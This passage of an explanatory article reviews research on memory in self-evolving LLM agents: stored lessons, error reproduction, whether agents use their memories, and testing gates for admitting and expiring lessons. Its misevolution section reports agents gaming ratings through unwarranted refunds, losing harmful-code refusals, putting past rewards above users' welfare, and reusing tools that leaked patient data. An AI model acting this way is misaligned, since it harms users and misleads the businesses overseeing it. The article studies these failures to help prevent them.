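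Agents given only stored lessons did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations, by about 8 points on average. But they did worse than agents given plain trajectories in seven, and adding lessons to trajectories also made results worse in seven.

Those comparisons involve several differences at once, so Wang and colleagues also ran a version of their method that stored its guidance for later tasks. Storing the guidance lowered success in all four combinations of model and benchmark they tried. Llama's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen, the stronger model, had smaller drops, from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop. These results are the study's strongest evidence against keeping lessons.

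The advantage over plain trajectories is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried eight other settings with Qwen, changing how many records the agent retrieved and how quickly old outcomes lost weight. All eight still beat plain trajectories on ALFWorld, scoring 86.0% to 92.0%, but did worse than them on WebShop, scoring 44.7% to 50.0%. A builder who cannot tune these settings may do just as well by giving the agent a few past trajectories to read.

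Temporary guidance also required hardly any extra calls to the model. It averaged 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories, 10.2 for lessons and 9.5 for the two together. But a low number of calls can also be a sign of failure. With both kinds of memory, Llama made only about 1.2 calls per ScienceWorld task, compared with 5.3 for trajectories alone, so it probably ended many attempts almost immediately. A false lesson is only one possible reason.

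Ouyang and colleagues found lessons more useful than trajectories, but Wang and colleagues, using different models and tasks, found the opposite. The results from Wang and colleagues are a reason to doubt that storing lessons helps in general, but they don't show that ReasoningBank or Agentic Context Engineering fails, because neither system was tested.

### How errors get back into memory

Wang and colleagues partly explain the harm by distinguishing two ways an error can last. In error propagation, a stored error affects what the agent does later. In error reproduction, that behaviour leads the model to record the error again as a new lesson.

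Suppose an agent stores the false lesson that microwaves are in cabinets. On its next ten tasks it searches the cabinets first, then finds the microwave on the worktop and heats the food. When the model looks for a pattern in these ten successful trajectories, it may conclude that checking the cabinets is part of heating food. Deleting the original lesson leaves this new one in place, along with the ten trajectories from which the model can infer it again.

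If the agent records which lessons it had read before each attempt, a builder can trace which later lessons may have come from a bad one, much as a truth maintenance system traces the consequences of a withdrawn belief. But the record shows only that the agent had read the bad lesson, so the builder has to check separately whether the agent followed it and whether later lessons repeat the error.

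The probability that a new lesson has a faulty ancestor, is faulty itself and enters the store is

q × α × η,

where q is the probability that the model writes the lesson from trajectories made under a faulty one, α is the probability that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η is the probability that the agent stores it in that case. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 18%. A check that stops most faulty lessons and lowers η to 0.2 reduces it to 4%. A builder can also lower q by leaving out trajectories made under suspect lessons. The formula describes a single step, so it cannot predict whether errors will multiply over many generations.

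The evidence that reproduction happens is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents' success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than other lessons. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld. Another plausible explanation for this association is that agents retrieve both the old lesson and its descendant mainly on hard tasks, which would make both look harmful even if they were true. Wang and colleagues did not report how many lessons were in each group, and the flags do not show whether two lessons contain the same mistake.

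Anti-persistence would not remove the problem completely either, because it only prevents the agent from reusing the faulty guidance directly. Temporary guidance still affects what the agent does, the trajectory records those actions, and the model may learn the same mistake from that record on a later task.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues had a stronger model write pairs of skills, one correct and one wrong, for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with correct ones (about five more tasks) and 20% with wrong ones (about one fewer). The sample is small, but the result suggests that lessons are worth having if a builder can make sure that most of them are true.

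### Do agents use what they have stored?

A higher success rate does not prove that an agent learned from its memory. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by tampering with the records that agents retrieved, since spoiling a record should change the behaviour of an agent that relies on it. They studied four systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with 13 models in nine environments.

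Researchers deleted the content of agents' past trajectories, shuffled the steps or substituted trajectories from unrelated tasks, and success usually fell sharply. For lessons, they also garbled important words or replaced the whole text with meaningless characters, but in most cases this made little difference. Larger models performed better overall but relied on their lessons no more than smaller ones did.

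Agents seemed to ignore the content of lessons even when they had no trajectories to read. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, and removing them lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless characters barely lowered success, and sometimes raised it slightly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a block of text in the prompt, regardless of its content.

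Ouyang and colleagues used a model to judge their agent's attempts, and it was right only 72.7% of the time. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate stayed about the same, so they concluded that ReasoningBank tolerates errors in judgement. But the success rate would also stay the same if the content of the lessons had little effect on what the agent did.

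However, the experiment with correct and wrong skills shows that agents do follow some lessons. Zhao and colleagues also looked at WebArena tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, the lesson had distracted the agent from its goal in 62% to 79% of these cases, depending on the website. Gemini 2.5 Flash more often trusted an outdated assumption about a page or drew a conclusion without checking. Agents may find a clear, relevant but wrong lesson much harder to disregard than a garbled or irrelevant one.

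Zhao and colleagues recommend specifying in each lesson exactly when it applies and what to do, and suggest retrieving lessons only when the agent needs them. On general-knowledge questions, for example, the models mostly had the knowledge they needed already, and neither trajectories nor lessons made much difference.

### When experience teaches the wrong goal

A lesson can be true and still make an agent behave badly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this misevolution. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software faults and summarizing its strategies, and nobody tried to corrupt it. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced harmful code for 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%.

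In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models a history of actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing had earned good feedback, so Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose previously rewarded actions over the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the history.

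The researchers wrote those histories themselves, so the 60% does not show how often agents would pick up such habits on their own. But they also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent built up its own memory. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned from this that refunds bring high ratings.

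That was true, but it was not what the business wanted the agent to pursue. Discarding lessons after each task would not solve the problem, because the trajectory and its high rating would remain, and the model could draw the same conclusion each time it read them. The measure of success is at fault, as it was when Eurisko's heuristic H59 earned a high score by being credited with discoveries it had not made.

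Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the share of cases in which models put past rewards first fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Neither figure returned to the level seen when agents had no memory.

Skills stored as programs carry a further risk. Shao and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task in which careless reuse of the tool could do damage. Eight models acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool on a task it did not suit. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

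### Which lessons to let in

The simplest way for an agent to decide whether to store a lesson is to check whether the attempt succeeded, or whether the lesson helps when it tries the same task again. This takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the lesson applies to other tasks, and the agent may be wrong about whether it succeeded. If half of all attempts succeed and a judge correctly identifies 72.7% of both successes and failures, 27% of the attempts it labels as successes are failures.

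Outside verification is stronger. A test program can check whether code works, a database can show whether an order went through, or a person can supply the right answer. A separate model can also review each lesson, though it may share the agent's misconceptions. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review Qwen's lessons before storing them, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added a fixed set of the approved lessons to anti-persistence, which is guidance written for the task, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Lessons that a stronger model approves can still interfere with task-specific guidance.

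The strictest gate looks for situations where a lesson does harm. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) treats each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check. The agent adopts the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests with and without it.

For example, suppose a customer-service agent proposes the lesson "when a customer asks for a refund, grant it". Eight transfer tests would be new requests that the lesson should help with. Sixteen falsification tests would look similar but call for something else, such as a request for a refund on goods the customer has already used up. Another 16 regression tests would be past cases that the agent already handles well. The agent stores the lesson only if all three conditions hold:

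average gain on transfer tests ≥ 0.03,

share of falsification tests failed ≤ 0.05,

average loss on regression tests ≤ 0.01.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and a lesson fails a falsification test if it lowers the score or does not have its expected effect. If the lesson helps on the transfer tests but fails in one identifiable kind of case, the agent may narrow the lesson's condition once, say to faulty goods returned within 30 days, and test it again. The tests must check decisions against the company's refund policy rather than the customer's rating, because granting every refund would pass a check based on ratings.

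In one run, the agent stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 helped enough on the transfer tests but did not meet the gate's other requirements, with an average failure rate of 22.8% on the falsification tests. If the gate had tested only whether a lesson helped on similar tasks, the agent would have stored those 101 as well, nearly doubling the total.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the gate one at a time:

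| Gate | WebArena | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 39.8% | 78.8% |
| Without falsification tests | 37.4% | 75.8% |
| Without regression tests | 38.2% | 76.9% |
| Without transfer tests | 36.8% | 74.9% |
| A language model decides | 36.7% | 74.1% |

Removing falsification tests from the full gate raised the share of stored lessons that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%, but changed overall success by only 2 to 3 points. A builder who tracked only success rates would therefore have little warning of the increase in harmful lessons.

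With the same DeepSeek model, Tang and colleagues' agent scored 78.8% on AppWorld, compared with 68.2% for Agentic Context Engineering. The second figure is nearly identical to the one Zhang and colleagues reported, so the two systems probably did not run under the same conditions.

Sixteen is also a small number of falsification tests. If each counts once, a limit of 5% means the lesson must pass all of them. A lesson that does harm in 10% of such situations would still pass 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), and one that does harm in 5% would pass 44% of the time. Reducing that 44% to 5% would take 59 tests, with the lesson still required to pass them all.

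Testing already takes a lot of computation. Running 40 tests both with and without a lesson takes 80 runs, so testing 380 proposed lessons could take about 30,000 runs, or nearly 300 for every lesson stored. That may be reasonable for a lesson that thousands of later tasks will use. For a rarely needed lesson, keeping the trajectories and writing guidance when the need arises takes less computation. The tests also need a reliable way to check results, which simulated apps and shops provide but many open environments do not.

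### How to admit, test and expire a lesson

Even a lesson that passes every test may stop being true, for instance when a website changes its layout. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework in which each memory loses relevance over time according to

w = exp(−(Δ/η)^κ),

where Δ is the time since the agent last retrieved it successfully, η sets how quickly it fades, and κ sets the shape of the decline. The agent removes or archives a memory when w falls below a threshold. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, w is 61% after 15 days and 14% after 60. If κ is 2, the memory stays fresh for longer at first, with 78% after 15 days, but then fades quickly to 2% after 60.

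This rule suits memories that go out of date because nobody needs them any more. It suits lessons about rare dangers less well, since an agent may need them only once a year. A false lesson can also stay in memory indefinitely if the agent keeps retrieving it. It is safer to retest a lesson when w is low and delete it only if it fails.

The following procedure combines these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

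1. Save each trajectory with its outcome, the date, the model's version and the lessons the agent had read. Add and remove entries one at a time, and never let the model rewrite the whole memory.

2. Write guidance from past trajectories when a task needs it, and discard it afterwards. Propose a permanent lesson only when the same guidance keeps proving useful, and count only trajectories in which the agent had not already read it.

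3. State when the lesson applies, what the agent should do, what should happen and how to check. Use a check that the agent cannot satisfy just by pleasing whoever rates it.

4. Test the lesson in a temporary copy of the agent, on new tasks it should help with, on similar tasks where it should not apply, and on tasks the agent already does well. Include requests that the agent should refuse. Run the tests again with an irrelevant text in place of the lesson, to see whether its content makes any difference.

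5. Store the lesson if it passes. If it fails only in one kind of situation, narrow its condition once and repeat the tests with new examples. Otherwise reject it, but keep the trajectories.

6. Give the lesson a review date that reflects how quickly its subject changes, and test it again then. Stop using it sooner if it leads to repeated failures or if the model, the tools or the rules of the task change. Test the stored lessons together from time to time as well, since lessons that are harmless one by one may weaken an agent's safeguards in combination.

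7. When a lesson turns out to be wrong, suspend every lesson the model inferred from trajectories made under it. Test each of these again, and leave those trajectories out when writing new guidance until someone has checked whether they contain the same mistake.
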